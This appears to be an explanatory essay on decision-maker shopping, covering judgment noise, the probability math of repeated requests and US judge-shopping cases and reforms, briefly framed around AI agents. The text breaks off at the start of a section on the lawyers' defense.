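# Shopping for a favorable decision-maker: how institutions limit it, and which limits work for AI agents

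## Why asking a second decision-maker can pay

A child whose mother refuses an ice cream before dinner may ask the father instead. Adults do this too, with courts, benefit offices, journals, doctors and call centers. This is called decision-maker shopping, which means seeking out a person or system likely to say yes, or asking repeatedly until one does. Institutions limit it with rules about who decides, how often a person may ask, and who can see the earlier answers. AI agents (programs that use a language model to make decisions or carry out tasks) are a new kind of case for these rules. A caller can put the same request to an agent many times in fresh sessions, for very little money, and the agent may keep no memory of having refused.

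A child who knows that the father is the more lenient parent can ask him first. This is choosing, which means picking a known decision-maker before making the request. A child who asks the mother, hears no, and then asks the father, or asks the mother again an hour later, is redrawing, which means repeating the request in the hope of a different answer. Unlike choosing, redrawing requires no information about the decision-makers, but it takes time and works only if the first refusal doesn't bind whoever answers next.

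In litigation, forum shopping means choosing among courts for their law, their procedure or the likely outcome. *Where a Suit Can Proceed*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the rules on where to sue limit forum shopping in some circumstances but often leave a plaintiff several courts to choose from. Judge shopping, a narrower term, means trying to get or avoid a particular judge.

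### How much the answers vary

Neither tactic would work if every decision-maker always gave the same answer to the same request. *Noise*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, opens with a customer of a global financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application file to two of the firm's offices. Staff in both offices had the same guidelines but gave very different quotes. This is between-decider variation, where different decision-makers give different answers to the same case. In within-decider variation, one decision-maker gives different answers to the same case on different occasions.

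*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes noise, which is unwanted variation in professional judgments, from bias, which is the average error. If every loan officer in a bank is too strict by the same amount, that is bias, and an applicant gains nothing by going to another officer. But if the officers' decisions scatter around the right answer, any one applicant has good reason to try a second officer, even though the bank as a whole may look fair on average.

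Sibony and Sunstein, in their own summary of *Noise*, describe three sources of scatter. Level noise is a difference in overall severity: Judge A is tougher than Judge B across the board. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, so that a generally lenient judge may still come down hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the same judge deciding differently when tired or in a hurry. *Noise* treats this last source as a part of pattern noise, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the sum as

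system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The squares are there because each term is a standard deviation, and for independent sources of scatter it is the variances that add up.

Each source of noise favors a different tactic. Level noise gives decision-makers reputations for leniency or severity, and an applicant who knows those reputations can choose a lenient one. An applicant can also benefit from stable pattern noise by choosing, but has to know how a given decision-maker treats this sort of case, which is harder to find out. Occasion noise helps an applicant choose only if they can predict the good days, but it does mean that a second request to the same person can succeed.

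Decision-makers can differ widely on the same case. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts the same company to value from the same accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

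Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) separated severity from taste in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, using 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to biomedical papers on the recommendation platform H1 Connect. Differences between the experts accounted for 61% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the papers and their journals for 7%. Overall severity made up only 11.5 points of the 61, and the other 49.5 came from experts giving different weight to the same features of a paper. Shuffling the descriptions of the papers at random reduced that 49.5% share to 0.6%, so the flexibility of the statistical model doesn't account for it. The 7% comes from papers that had little room to differ, because experts on H1 Connect pick the papers they rate and the lowest grade available is "Good". The case itself would presumably count for more in an office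 that sees both hopeless and excellent requests.

Variation within one decision-maker is harder to observe, because the same person has to judge the same case twice without noticing. Jason Collins checked the original research for a blog post and gives a correlation of 0.63 between pathologists' first and second readings of the same biopsies. When software developers estimated the same project twice, their two estimates differed by a median of 71%. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman says that people contradict themselves when they meet a problem again and don't recognize it. A decision-maker who remembers refusing a request is more likely to refuse it again.

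Decision-makers also disagree more on some cases than on others. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, a panel of expert pathologists reviewed the same 792 slides. Individual pathologists classified between 18.8% and 28.9% of the slides as invasive melanoma. The panel failed to reach a majority 33% of the time on the earliest-stage invasive tumors, compared with less than 3.5% for the more advanced stages. Officials and judges face similarly close calls, which are requests that a decision-maker could either grant or refuse under the same rules and facts. A person has the most to gain from asking a second time in these cases.

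### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Another try is worthwhile as long as the probability of success times the value of the prize exceeds the cost of trying. The economist Martin Weitzman solved the general version of this problem in 1979, and *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) surveys later work. A searcher faces closed boxes, pays a cost c to open each one, and may keep a single prize. Weitzman proved that each box has a reservation value σ, which solves c = E[max(v − σ, 0)], where v is the uncertain prize inside. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of σ and stop once the best prize found exceeds every remaining σ. For a box that holds a prize V with probability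 p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes c = p(V − σ), so σ = V − c/p. This is positive, and opening the box is better than leaving with nothing, exactly when pV > c.

This condition doesn't depend on past refusals. If p stays the same, an applicant who had reason to ask once has the same reason to ask again after ten refusals, and will stop only after getting a yes or running out of money or options.

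Weitzman's example also shows why variable outcomes can be valuable to a person who may keep the best result. Box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal chances. Box B costs 20 and holds 240 one time in five, otherwise nothing. Box A is better on average and much safer, but the searcher should open B first, because a failure costs only the fee and A is still available. An applicant is in the same position if they can go to a lenient but erratic official first and a predictable one later.

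The incentive to apply depends as much on the size of the prize as on the odds of winning it. A $50 fee deters applicants whose chance is below 5% when the prize is $1,000, but only those below 0.05% when the prize is $100,000. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) analyzes a different penalty, where the organizer shuts applicants out for a time. Excluded applicants lose the chance at later prizes, so in that model the penalty grows in proportion to the prize, and weak applicants stay out however large the prize is.

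Real decision-makers differ, so it matters who answers the second request. Suppose half the decision-makers in an office approve a certain kind of request 60% of the time and the other half approve it 10% of the time. An applicant who can't tell them apart and asks once succeeds 35% of the time. Asking three times may or may not improve those odds, as follows.

| Who answers the three requests | Chance of at least one yes |
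|---|---|
| Three fresh deciders | 72.5% |
| One decider whose answer varies | 60.4% |
| One decider who never changes position | 35% |

If an applicant asks three different deciders, each request has a 35% chance of a yes, so the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.65³, or 72.5%. If the applicant asks the same decider three times and the answers can vary, the chance is 93.6% with a lenient decider and 27.1% with a strict one, which averages to 60.4%. A decider who never changes position repeats the first answer, so the chance stays at 35%.

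The first two rows differ because a refusal is evidence about the person who gave it. After one no, there is about a 69% chance that the decider is strict, and the chance of a yes from that decider falls from 35% to about 25%. After a second no, it falls to about 18%. If the prize is worth $1,000 and each request costs $200, a third request to the same decider isn't worth making because it returns only about $180 on average, while a request to a new decider returns $350 on average every time.

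An applicant can also do well here by choosing whom to ask. Someone who knows which deciders are lenient succeeds 60% of the time with a single request, slightly more often than someone who asks two deciders without knowing how lenient either is (57.8%).

### What redrawing does to screening

Most offices that grant requests try to tell good claims from bad ones. A test that does this well when claimants get one attempt can do it badly when they get ten. Suppose reviewers approve a weak claim 5% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent.

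| Attempts allowed | Weak claim passes | Strong claim passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 99% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 99.9% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | almost 100% | 2.5 |

The reviewers are just as good at their work in the bottom row as in the top one. Each additional review gives a weak claim another chance of approval, but a strong claim's chance is soon so high that it has little room to rise.

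The effect of repeat applications on an office depends on who applies. Suppose 1,000 people hold weak claims and 100 hold strong ones, and the office approves 50 weak claims and 90 strong ones in a single round. If everyone can apply up to ten times and keeps trying until they succeed or run out of attempts, the office approves about 400 weak claims and the 100 strong ones. Its workload rises from 1,100 requests to roughly 8,100, because people with weak claims file eight times on average and those with strong claims hardly more than once. Repeated attempts also make automated tests less reliable. In simulations in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026), a useless add-on for AI agents passed its admission test 42.4% of the time when its author could submit it 20 times.

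All of this assumes that reviewers decide independently, which can overstate the benefit of asking again. If one reviewer spots a flaw, the next may spot it too, so ten attempts can help less than ten independent ones would. The example with strict and lenient deciders shows roughly how much this can matter.

### When the first refusal was wrong

Allowing a second request can correct a mistake by the first decision-maker. In the table above, a tenth of the strong claims are rejected on the first attempt. A second attempt raises the pass rate by 9 percentage points for strong claims and 4.75 for weak ones. A third raises it by another 0.9 points for strong claims and 4.5 for weak ones. On these numbers, the first retry helps people with strong claims more than people with weak ones, but every later retry helps people with weak claims more.

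Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives a reason to let the disappointed party decide whether to ask again. Litigants have information about which decisions were wrong. If they start the appeals, a higher tribunal can use that information while hearing only a fraction of cases, which may be cheaper than improving every trial. In the stopping condition, someone mistakenly refused has a high p at the second hearing, so asking again is worth the cost. If the second tribunal is reasonably accurate, p should be low for someone correctly refused.

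American health insurers reverse many of their refusals on appeal. They often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the results that the largest insurers had to publish for 2025. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for older people), 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Patients and doctors rarely appeal, so these are not error rates for refusals in general. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents, in which case the second request was not really the same one.

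Asking for a second opinion is ordinary good practice in medicine. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review, found reports of changes to the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases. A changed recommendation isn't necessarily a better one, so it is more useful to compare opinions against treatment guidelines, as a German study did. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* followed 584 patients who sought a second opinion at one cancer center. The first opinion had been complete and in line with the guidelines for 54.5% of them, and in line but incomplete for another 13.2%. Patients who seek a second opinion may have had grounds for doubting the first, so the figures for cancer patients in general are probably better.

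The effect of extra answers depends a good deal on what a person does with them. Sibony and Sunstein recommend collecting several judgments and taking the majority or the average, as some hospitals do with five or six doctors. A shopper instead keeps the one yes and discards the other answers. With the strong and weak claims from the table, a majority vote of three reviewers would pass 97.2% of the strong claims and 0.7% of the weak. If an applicant needed only one yes from the same three reviewers, 99.9% of the strong claims and 14.3% of the weak would pass.

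There are a few kinds of rules against decision-maker shopping, and each affects a different part of this arithmetic. Random assignment chooses who decides by a draw that neither the applicant nor the decision-maker controls. This policy "deters judge-shopping", according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). A bar on refiling limits the number of tries by letting a refusal stand unless the applicant brings new facts or grounds. Record linkage lets each decision-maker see earlier requests and their outcomes, so a second try is no longer independent of the first. Fees and waiting periods make each try more expensive or slower. Precedent, an earlier decision that later decision-makers must or do follow in similar cases, reduces the variation between decision-makers.

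## Choosing a judge by choosing where to sue

Forum shopping is an accepted litigation strategy in the United States, according to *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026). Defendants can respond to a plaintiff's choice of court by objecting to the venue or moving the case from state to federal court.

Courts are much less tolerant of judge shopping. Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* cites scores of decisions rebuking attorneys for it. A lawyer who breaks no court rule can still breach an ethical duty by maneuvering for a friendlier judge.

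A plaintiff who picks a court gets its precedents and its group of judges, but normally has to accept whichever judge the court randomly assigns. Choosing the court can still be an advantage. According to an explainer from Northeastern University (2025), Republicans do better in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas, and Democrats in the First, which includes Massachusetts. In some federal trial courts, though, a plaintiff can also choose the judge.

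### How the courthouse can determine the judge

The federal trial courts sit in 94 districts. Many large districts have several courthouses, each serving a group of counties called a division, so that people far from the main courthouse don't have to travel to it. The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* counts 55 districts with divisions as of 2018.

A plaintiff starts by picking a district. Brennan Center's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025) notes that someone suing the federal government can generally file in any district where they can show a local connection. The plaintiff then picks a division. In 1988 Congress repealed a statute that had generally required plaintiffs to file in the division where the defendant lived, and many districts now accept a suit in any division.

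The district's assignment rule then determines who hears the case. In the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, which both have many divisions, the clerk draws from all the district's judges, whichever division the plaintiff filed in. Other districts give each division's cases to the judges who sit there. If a division has only one judge, the plaintiff knows before filing who that judge will be. Lawyers can file electronically, so they may not have to visit the town where the judge sits.

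The American Bar Association relies on research by Alex Botoman, who found 35 divisions where a single judge heard more than half the cases. Eleven of them were in Texas. Botoman didn't have data for every district, so there may have been more.

A defendant can object that the case belongs elsewhere, but the judge the plaintiff chose rules on that objection, and the Brennan Center notes that the ruling is hard to appeal.

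### Patent suits in Waco

The Waco division of the Western District of Texas had one district judge, Alan Albright. Patent owners filed a total of five cases there in 2016 and 2017, and nearly 1,000 in 2019 and 2020. At one point almost a quarter of all patent litigation in the country was pending before Albright.

According to the Brennan Center, the judge had tried to attract these cases. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that Waco and similar places appeal to patent owners because their procedures give patent owners leverage in settlement talks. A plaintiff can therefore benefit from a particular judge without expecting the judge to favor its view of the law, because a defendant facing an expensive or risky process may settle before any ruling on the merits.

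Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, complained in November 2021 about the concentration of patent cases, and Chief Justice John Roberts called for a study. On July 25, 2022, the Western District ordered its clerk to assign new Waco patent cases at random among twelve judges. If each judge was equally likely to be assigned, a patent owner filing in Waco then had about an 8% chance of getting any particular one.

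The Brennan Center reports that the Waco judge's share of cases then "plummeted". The draw among twelve judges accounts for part of that fall, because it cuts one judge's share even if plaintiffs keep filing as before. The order covered only patent cases in one district. Plaintiffs could still file other kinds of suit in Waco to get its judge, and *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* still names Marshall, in the Eastern District of Texas, as a place where patent suits are concentrated.

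### Suits against federal policies in Amarillo

Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas, also has a single federal judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, who worked as an advocate for conservative Christian causes before joining the bench. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion organization based in Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo shortly after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. It then sued there over the federal approval of mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortion.

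Kacsmaryk suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and later threw out the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing (they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue). In January 2025 Kacsmaryk allowed Idaho, Kansas and Missouri to continue the challenge.

Texas has used small divisions more regularly. The American Bar Association cites a court brief by the law professor Stephen Vladeck on 19 suits that Texas filed against federal policies in 2021 and 2022. Texas filed seven of them in single-judge divisions and eight in two-judge divisions. In 18 of the 19, the judge was an appointee of the party opposed to the administration. Even if 70% of the available judges had been such appointees, random assignment would have put 18 or more of the suits before such judges about 1% of the time. The Justice Department later counted 28 such suits,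 all in seven divisions, according to a court filing that Law & Crime quotes.

Knowing the judge also affects what a plaintiff asks for. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for random assignment, argues that lawyers who don't know which judge will hear a case have to moderate their claims to suit several possible judges. A plaintiff who can pick the judge doesn't need to, and may find one who has already ruled for someone else on nearly identical claims.

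Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to Biden and Trump immigration policies and found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both engaged in forum shopping, but only conservatives engaged in judge shopping, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). Liberal plaintiffs may have refrained more for lack of opportunity than on principle. The Brennan Center notes that single-judge divisions are more common in rural and conservative areas, so liberal plaintiffs have fewer sympathetic judges to pick this way.

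### The 2024 policy

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted a policy against this tactic in March 2024. *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) states that district courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to civil suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a federal law nationwide or a state law statewide. "Law" includes regulations, agency policies and executive orders. The clerk would draw a judge from the whole district, whichever courthouse the plaintiff filed in.

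An ordinary patent suit falls outside this policy, because a patent owner who sues a competitor isn't asking the court to block a law. The accompanying guidance covers all civil cases, expressly including patent cases, and encourages courts to avoid practices that make a case likely to go to a particular judge. For example, a court could assign certain types of case randomly among all the judges in its district, or have a single-judge division share its cases with judges elsewhere. The guidance excludes criminal cases, and its drafters did not consider bankruptcy. But a 2023 article by Adam Levitin, quoted by the American Bar Association, calls judge shopping "standard practice" in large corporate bankruptcies.

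To apply the policy, the clerk has to know which cases qualify before any judge has looked at them. The clerk in the Northern District of Texas raised this as a practical problem, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Forum Shoppers Beware*. The Judicial Conference suggests that plaintiffs who want a statewide or nationwide order say so on the civil cover sheet, a form they file with the complaint. A plaintiff might evade this by filing a narrower suit and asking for a broader order after a judge is assigned. The guidance therefore suggests reassigning the case at random if the plaintiff makes that request within 30 days, or before any significant steps in the case.

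None of this binds the district courts. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 137, lets each court with more than one judge divide its work by its own rules, and the regional judicial council steps in only if the judges can't agree. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) reports that a spokesperson for the courts' administrative office said the policy should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion.

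After the judges of the Northern District of Texas met on March 27, 2024, Chief Judge David Godbey told Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer that they would not follow the policy, The Texas Tribune reported. The Southern District of Texas said it had the policy "under advisement". The Brennan Center lists districts in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia that changed their rules to comply.

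The number of districts that comply is a poor measure of the policy's success, because a plaintiff who wants to block a federal policy needs only one district that still lets plaintiffs pick a judge. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, continued to allow this.

### Proposals for a binding rule

Shanor and the Brennan Center had already asked the federal judiciary for a binding rule in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023). The rule would require courts to choose randomly among a district's judges whenever a plaintiff seeks an injunction or declaration that may apply beyond the district.

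They also proposed a narrower version. It would apply only to injunctions reaching outside the district, and only if at least one plaintiff was a government body, lived outside the division, or was an organization with members outside it. This would cover the State of Texas and probably the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, but a local resident could still sue before the local judge.

The Justice Department also urged the judiciary to adopt a rule against judge shopping (Law360, *DOJ Wants Federal Rule Barring 'Judge Shopping'*). Some judges doubted that a rule could override the statute that leaves case assignment to each court. When the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Civil Rules discussed the subject in October 2024, an appeals judge worried that a binding rule could infringe the separation of powers and backfire (Bloomberg Law, *US Appellate Judge Urges Caution on Judge-Shopping Rule*,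 2024).

The proposal has moved slowly since then. In an October 2025 memo to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), Andrew Bradt, one of its academic advisers, wrote that the question was still on the agenda and that he and his colleagues were monitoring what district courts did. That December the committee described random assignment as "under active review". In May 2026 the committee (2026) recommended six rule changes for final adoption, none of them about assigning cases.

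A binding rule would take years even if the committee drafted one soon. The committee published the six changes for public comment in August 2025 and expected at least one to take effect in 2027.

Congress could act without waiting for the committee. Law360's *Dueling Bills Highlight Partisan Divide Over 'Judge Shopping'* reported that the two party leaders in the Senate introduced rival bills in 2024. Schumer's bill would have made the Judicial Conference's policy law. A House bill from April 2025 would have stopped judges in single-judge divisions from issuing nationwide injunctions, but it had not moved past referral to committee by that December, according to congress.wiki (2025).

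In July 2026 Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced a bill that goes further than the judiciary's policy. It would require every district court to assign civil cases at random and the appeals courts to assign judges to panels at random (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping*, 2026). Courts would also have to publish their procedures. Observers quoted in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* didn't expect the bill to make much difference.

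### After the limits on universal injunctions

Another way to discourage judge shopping is to limit what a plaintiff can win from a single judge. A universal injunction stops the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who never sued, so one sympathetic judge could halt a national program. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argued in a March 2025 fact sheet, *The Judicial Relief Clarification Act*, that ending these injunctions would reduce the incentive to look for such a judge.

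The Supreme Court largely ended universal injunctions in June 2025. In *Trump v. CASA*, it held that federal courts probably lack the authority to issue an injunction broader than is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The ruling reduced V, the value of winning in the stopping condition pV > c, for a plaintiff who wants to stop a policy everywhere.

Plaintiffs still have other ways to get a broad order. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so an order can protect the whole class. *CASA* led to an immediate spike in class cases, according to *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* (Overley, 2026). The Court also left open whether judges may set aside a federal regulation for everyone under the statute that governs agency decisions. Kacsmaryk had used that statute, rather than an injunction, to suspend the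 approval of mifepristone.

The Klermans found that neither *CASA* nor the 2024 policy had been effective in curbing forum or judge shopping, though they describe the evidence so far as limited. It comes from immigration cases, where both sides have unusually strong reasons to keep looking for favorable courts. *CASA* changed little for patent owners, because they were already seeking money or an order against a competitor.

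A plaintiff can also gain from an order that doesn't last. The Brennan Center points out that a trial judge can delay a national policy for months before the Supreme Court reverses the order. The judge's findings of fact can also shape the rest of the case.

### The case for letting plaintiffs choose

Defenders of the present system make a good argument that it preserves local access to judges. Roberts noted in his 2021 report on the judiciary that Congress created districts and divisions so that judges with ties to a community would serve the people who live there. Assigning cases randomly across a whole district could send a small-town dispute to a judge hundreds of miles away.

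This matters less in the cases that the 2024 policy covers. According to U.S. Courts, the committee behind the policy thinks the nearest courthouse becomes less important when a ruling will affect a whole state or the country. Mead adds that nobody has suggested Texas files in small divisions for convenience. The American Bar Association proposed an even lighter rule, under which a judge would be drawn at random from the whole district only if a party objected to the initial assignment.

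Plaintiffs have also traditionally had the first choice of forum, and some supporters of forum shopping argue that competition among courts for cases increases access to the courts and improves litigants' experiences. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville summarize this argument and raise a problem that both sides had overlooked. When plaintiffs crowd into a popular court, people whose cases can't go anywhere else must share its judges, who may make more mistakes when they are busy.

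Mead replies that the law tolerates forum shopping only where the choice serves some other purpose, such as letting people sue close to home. For instance, when several parties challenge the same federal regulation in different appeals courts, Congress has provided for one of those courts to be chosen at random.

In 2024, nearly 20 Republican senators objected on different grounds, arguing that Congress had left each court to decide how to assign its cases (The Washington Times, 2024). Tillis, who had complained about Waco in 2021, signed a letter with two other Republicans suggesting that chief judges could ignore the policy. The senators' reading of the statute is sound as far as the guidance goes, and the Judicial Conference itself acknowledges that courts have this discretion, but that doesn't make a court's assignment rule a good one.

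Defenders also say that Democrats do the same thing. In 2025 Senator John Barrasso called the federal district court in Massachusetts one of the Democrats' favorite venues and noted that Democratic presidents had appointed eleven of its thirteen judges. If all thirteen are equally likely to be assigned a case, a plaintiff there has about an 85% chance of getting a Democratic appointee.

The usual reply is that choosing a group of judges is different from choosing one. The Brennan Center compares this to the difference between a prosecutor who strikes some jurors from a random pool and one who puts jurors on the panel. The distinction matters less the more alike a district's judges are, and if nearly all of them would rule the same way, choosing the district helps a litigant almost as much as choosing the judge.

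*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that litigants have found judge shopping too useful to give up, and that reforms limited to one court or one area of law won't stop it. The article suggests that the only realistic solution may be to give both parties some ability to choose the judge. This would remove the plaintiff's one-sided advantage, but judges would no longer be assigned purely at random.

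### What random assignment leaves in place

A random draw removes the advantage of knowing the judges. In the earlier example of lenient and strict deciders, it would cut a well-informed applicant's chance from 60% to the 35% that everyone else has. But the deciders still disagree, so of two people with identical cases, one may have a 60% chance and the other 10%, depending on the draw. Reducing that gap requires another measure, such as precedent.

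Judges can differ widely in how they rule. In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2026) studied challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. In the lower courts, Trump's nominees were twice as likely to vote for the government as other Republican presidents' nominees, whose votes were statistically indistinguishable from those of Democratic nominees. Judges aged 55 or younger accounted for almost all of the difference between Trump's nominees and the rest. Even without politics, two fair judges who both apply the law might not always reach the same answer, as a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out.

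Drawing a judge at random within one district still lets the plaintiff choose the district, so the Klermans recommend drawing from judges across the country in cases of national importance.

Random assignment does little about parallel suits either. If four groups sue separately to block the same policy, each with an independent 35% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that at least one wins. When one universal injunction could stop the policy for everyone, the government had to win all four cases to keep enforcing it. *CASA* helps more here than random assignment, as long as class actions don't restore the same broad relief.

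Assignments that courts describe as random often have exceptions. A clerk may send a new case to a judge who already has a related one, or adjust the draw to balance workloads. Litigants can exploit these exceptions. The American Bar Association cites a 1988 article criticizing the government for using the related-case process to bring a suit against the Teamsters union before a judge it thought favorable. Court staff can also rig the draw. Mead cites a 1984 appeals decision, *United States v. August*, about a court clerk's conviction for directing cases to a particular judge.

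Federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three judges. In 2015 the law professors Adam Chilton and Marin Levy compared actual panels with randomly generated ones and found signs that assignment was not random. This could be because court staff arrange panels around judges' schedules and other constraints, so the result doesn't show that litigants picked the judges. The Judicial Conference recommends that courts publish their assignment practices in rules or orders, or at least on their websites, which would make unexplained departures from those practices easier to notice.

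Even when a court assigns judges at random, a plaintiff who dislikes the judge assigned has a reason to drop the case and file it again. A federal judge in Alabama sanctioned lawyers for this tactic in 2025.

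## Refiling a case or asking another judge after a refusal

The Alabama lawyers were challenging a state law that made it a felony to prescribe puberty blockers or hormones to transgender minors. The governor signed it on April 8, 2022, and it was due to take effect a month later. Two teams of lawyers had prepared suits to block it, and within twelve days their cases had come before six judges. One of those judges, Liles Burke, described what happened in *Boe v. Marshall* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025), an order on whether to punish the lawyers.

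### The Alabama suits

The first team, led by the National Center for Lesbian Rights and the Birmingham law firm Lightfoot, Franklin & White, filed *Ladinsky v. Ivey* in the Northern District of Alabama within hours of the signing. The first judge drawn at random withdrew. The second was a magistrate judge, who could decide the case only if all the parties consented, and some didn't. The third, drawn on April 14, was Judge Annemarie Axon. Melody Eagan, a Lightfoot lawyer, considered this a "favorable draw" because she thought Axon, as a mother, might be receptive to an argument about parents' right to make medical decisions for their children.

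The second team included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, an LGBTQ rights group. It filed *Walker v. Marshall* in the neighboring Middle District on April 11 and marked the suit as related to a closed case in which Judge Myron Thompson had ruled for transgender plaintiffs. James Esseks of the ACLU testified that the two cases overlapped in science and law, and that he expected Thompson to be a favorable judge. Before the court assigned the case, Carl Charles of Lambda Legal telephoned Thompson's chambers about it. The court randomly assigned it to Chief Judge Emily Marks instead. She transferred it to the Northern District, where *Ladinsky* was already pending, and that court randomly assigned it to Burke.

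On the afternoon of Friday, April 15, both teams and the state were ready to have Axon hear the two cases together. But Axon was in the middle of a four-defendant criminal trial, and at 4:41 she sent *Ladinsky* to Burke, citing "efficiency and judicial economy". Eagan had placed Burke near the bottom of her ranking of the district's judges because he had held elected office in Alabama and she thought he was socially conservative. A colleague's impression from that evening's call was that their chances before him were "slim to none". The *Walker* team dismissed its case at 6:24, and the *Ladinsky* team followed nine minutes later.

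The *Walker* team then gave up. The *Ladinsky* lawyers considered refiling in another division of the Northern District, but decided to recruit new plaintiffs and sue in the Middle District. They filed on April 19, and the doctor who had been the lead plaintiff in the first suit now served as an expert witness. This suit later became *Boe v. Marshall*. The court randomly assigned it to Judge Huffaker, then reassigned it the next day to Burke because he had presided over a related case.

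On May 13 Burke blocked the ban on puberty blockers and hormones, giving the plaintiffs everything they were still asking for. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, ruled against his order in August 2023, but it stayed in force until January 2024. The lawyers had spent several of the thirty days before the law took effect trying to avoid Burke.

### What a free second draw is worth

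These plaintiffs dismissed their cases before any judge had refused them anything. Refiling to draw a different judge can still help at that stage. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, lenient judges approve 60% of the time and strict judges 10%, and that a plaintiff can tell which kind they have drawn and may reject one judge. The chance of ending up with a lenient judge rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of success rises from 35% to 47.5%. With unlimited rejections, the chance of success approaches 60%, the same as if the plaintiff had chosen a lenient judge.

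Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41 gives a plaintiff something close to a single chance to reject a judge. Under Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i), a plaintiff can end a suit by filing a notice, without a judge's permission, if the defendant hasn't yet served an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). The plaintiff may then sue again, but after ending a second suit on the same claim by notice, can't bring that claim again. A court may also make a plaintiff who refiles pay the costs of the abandoned suit.

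These limits apply to plaintiffs rather than to their lawyers. The *Ladinsky* lawyers came back with new plaintiffs, who had never dismissed a suit and so could have dismissed the new one under Rule 41 without losing the claim. Lawyers who can keep finding willing plaintiffs could in principle repeat this many times, especially in a challenge to a law that affects many people.

### The inquiry and the sanctions

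Burke noticed the dismissals and Eagan's statement to a reporter that her team planned to refile. On April 18 he wrote in an order that the conduct could look like judge shopping, and he had the order sent to the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts. They set up a panel of three judges, one from each district, which summoned 39 lawyers and later narrowed its inquiry to eleven. According to its *Final Report of Inquiry* (2024), the panel's authority came from the courts' inherent power to deal with lawyers who abuse the judicial process. In October 2023 the panel concluded that all eleven had purposefully tried to get around random assignment and referred the matter to Burke.

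In February 2025 Burke publicly reprimanded Eagan and her Lightfoot colleague Jeffrey Doss for trying in bad faith to manipulate case assignments. He removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but didn't suspend them from practice. He also reprimanded Charles and fined him $5,000 for misleading the panel about the call to Thompson's chambers. Charles had denied four times that he made the call before admitting it. He wasn't on the team that filed the new suit, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'* notes, and has denied lying. Burke didn't sanction the other eight lawyers.

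Prosecutors later charged Charles with making a false statement, and he pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (June 2026) reported that a court had dismissed the charge in a sealed order.

### The lawyers' defense

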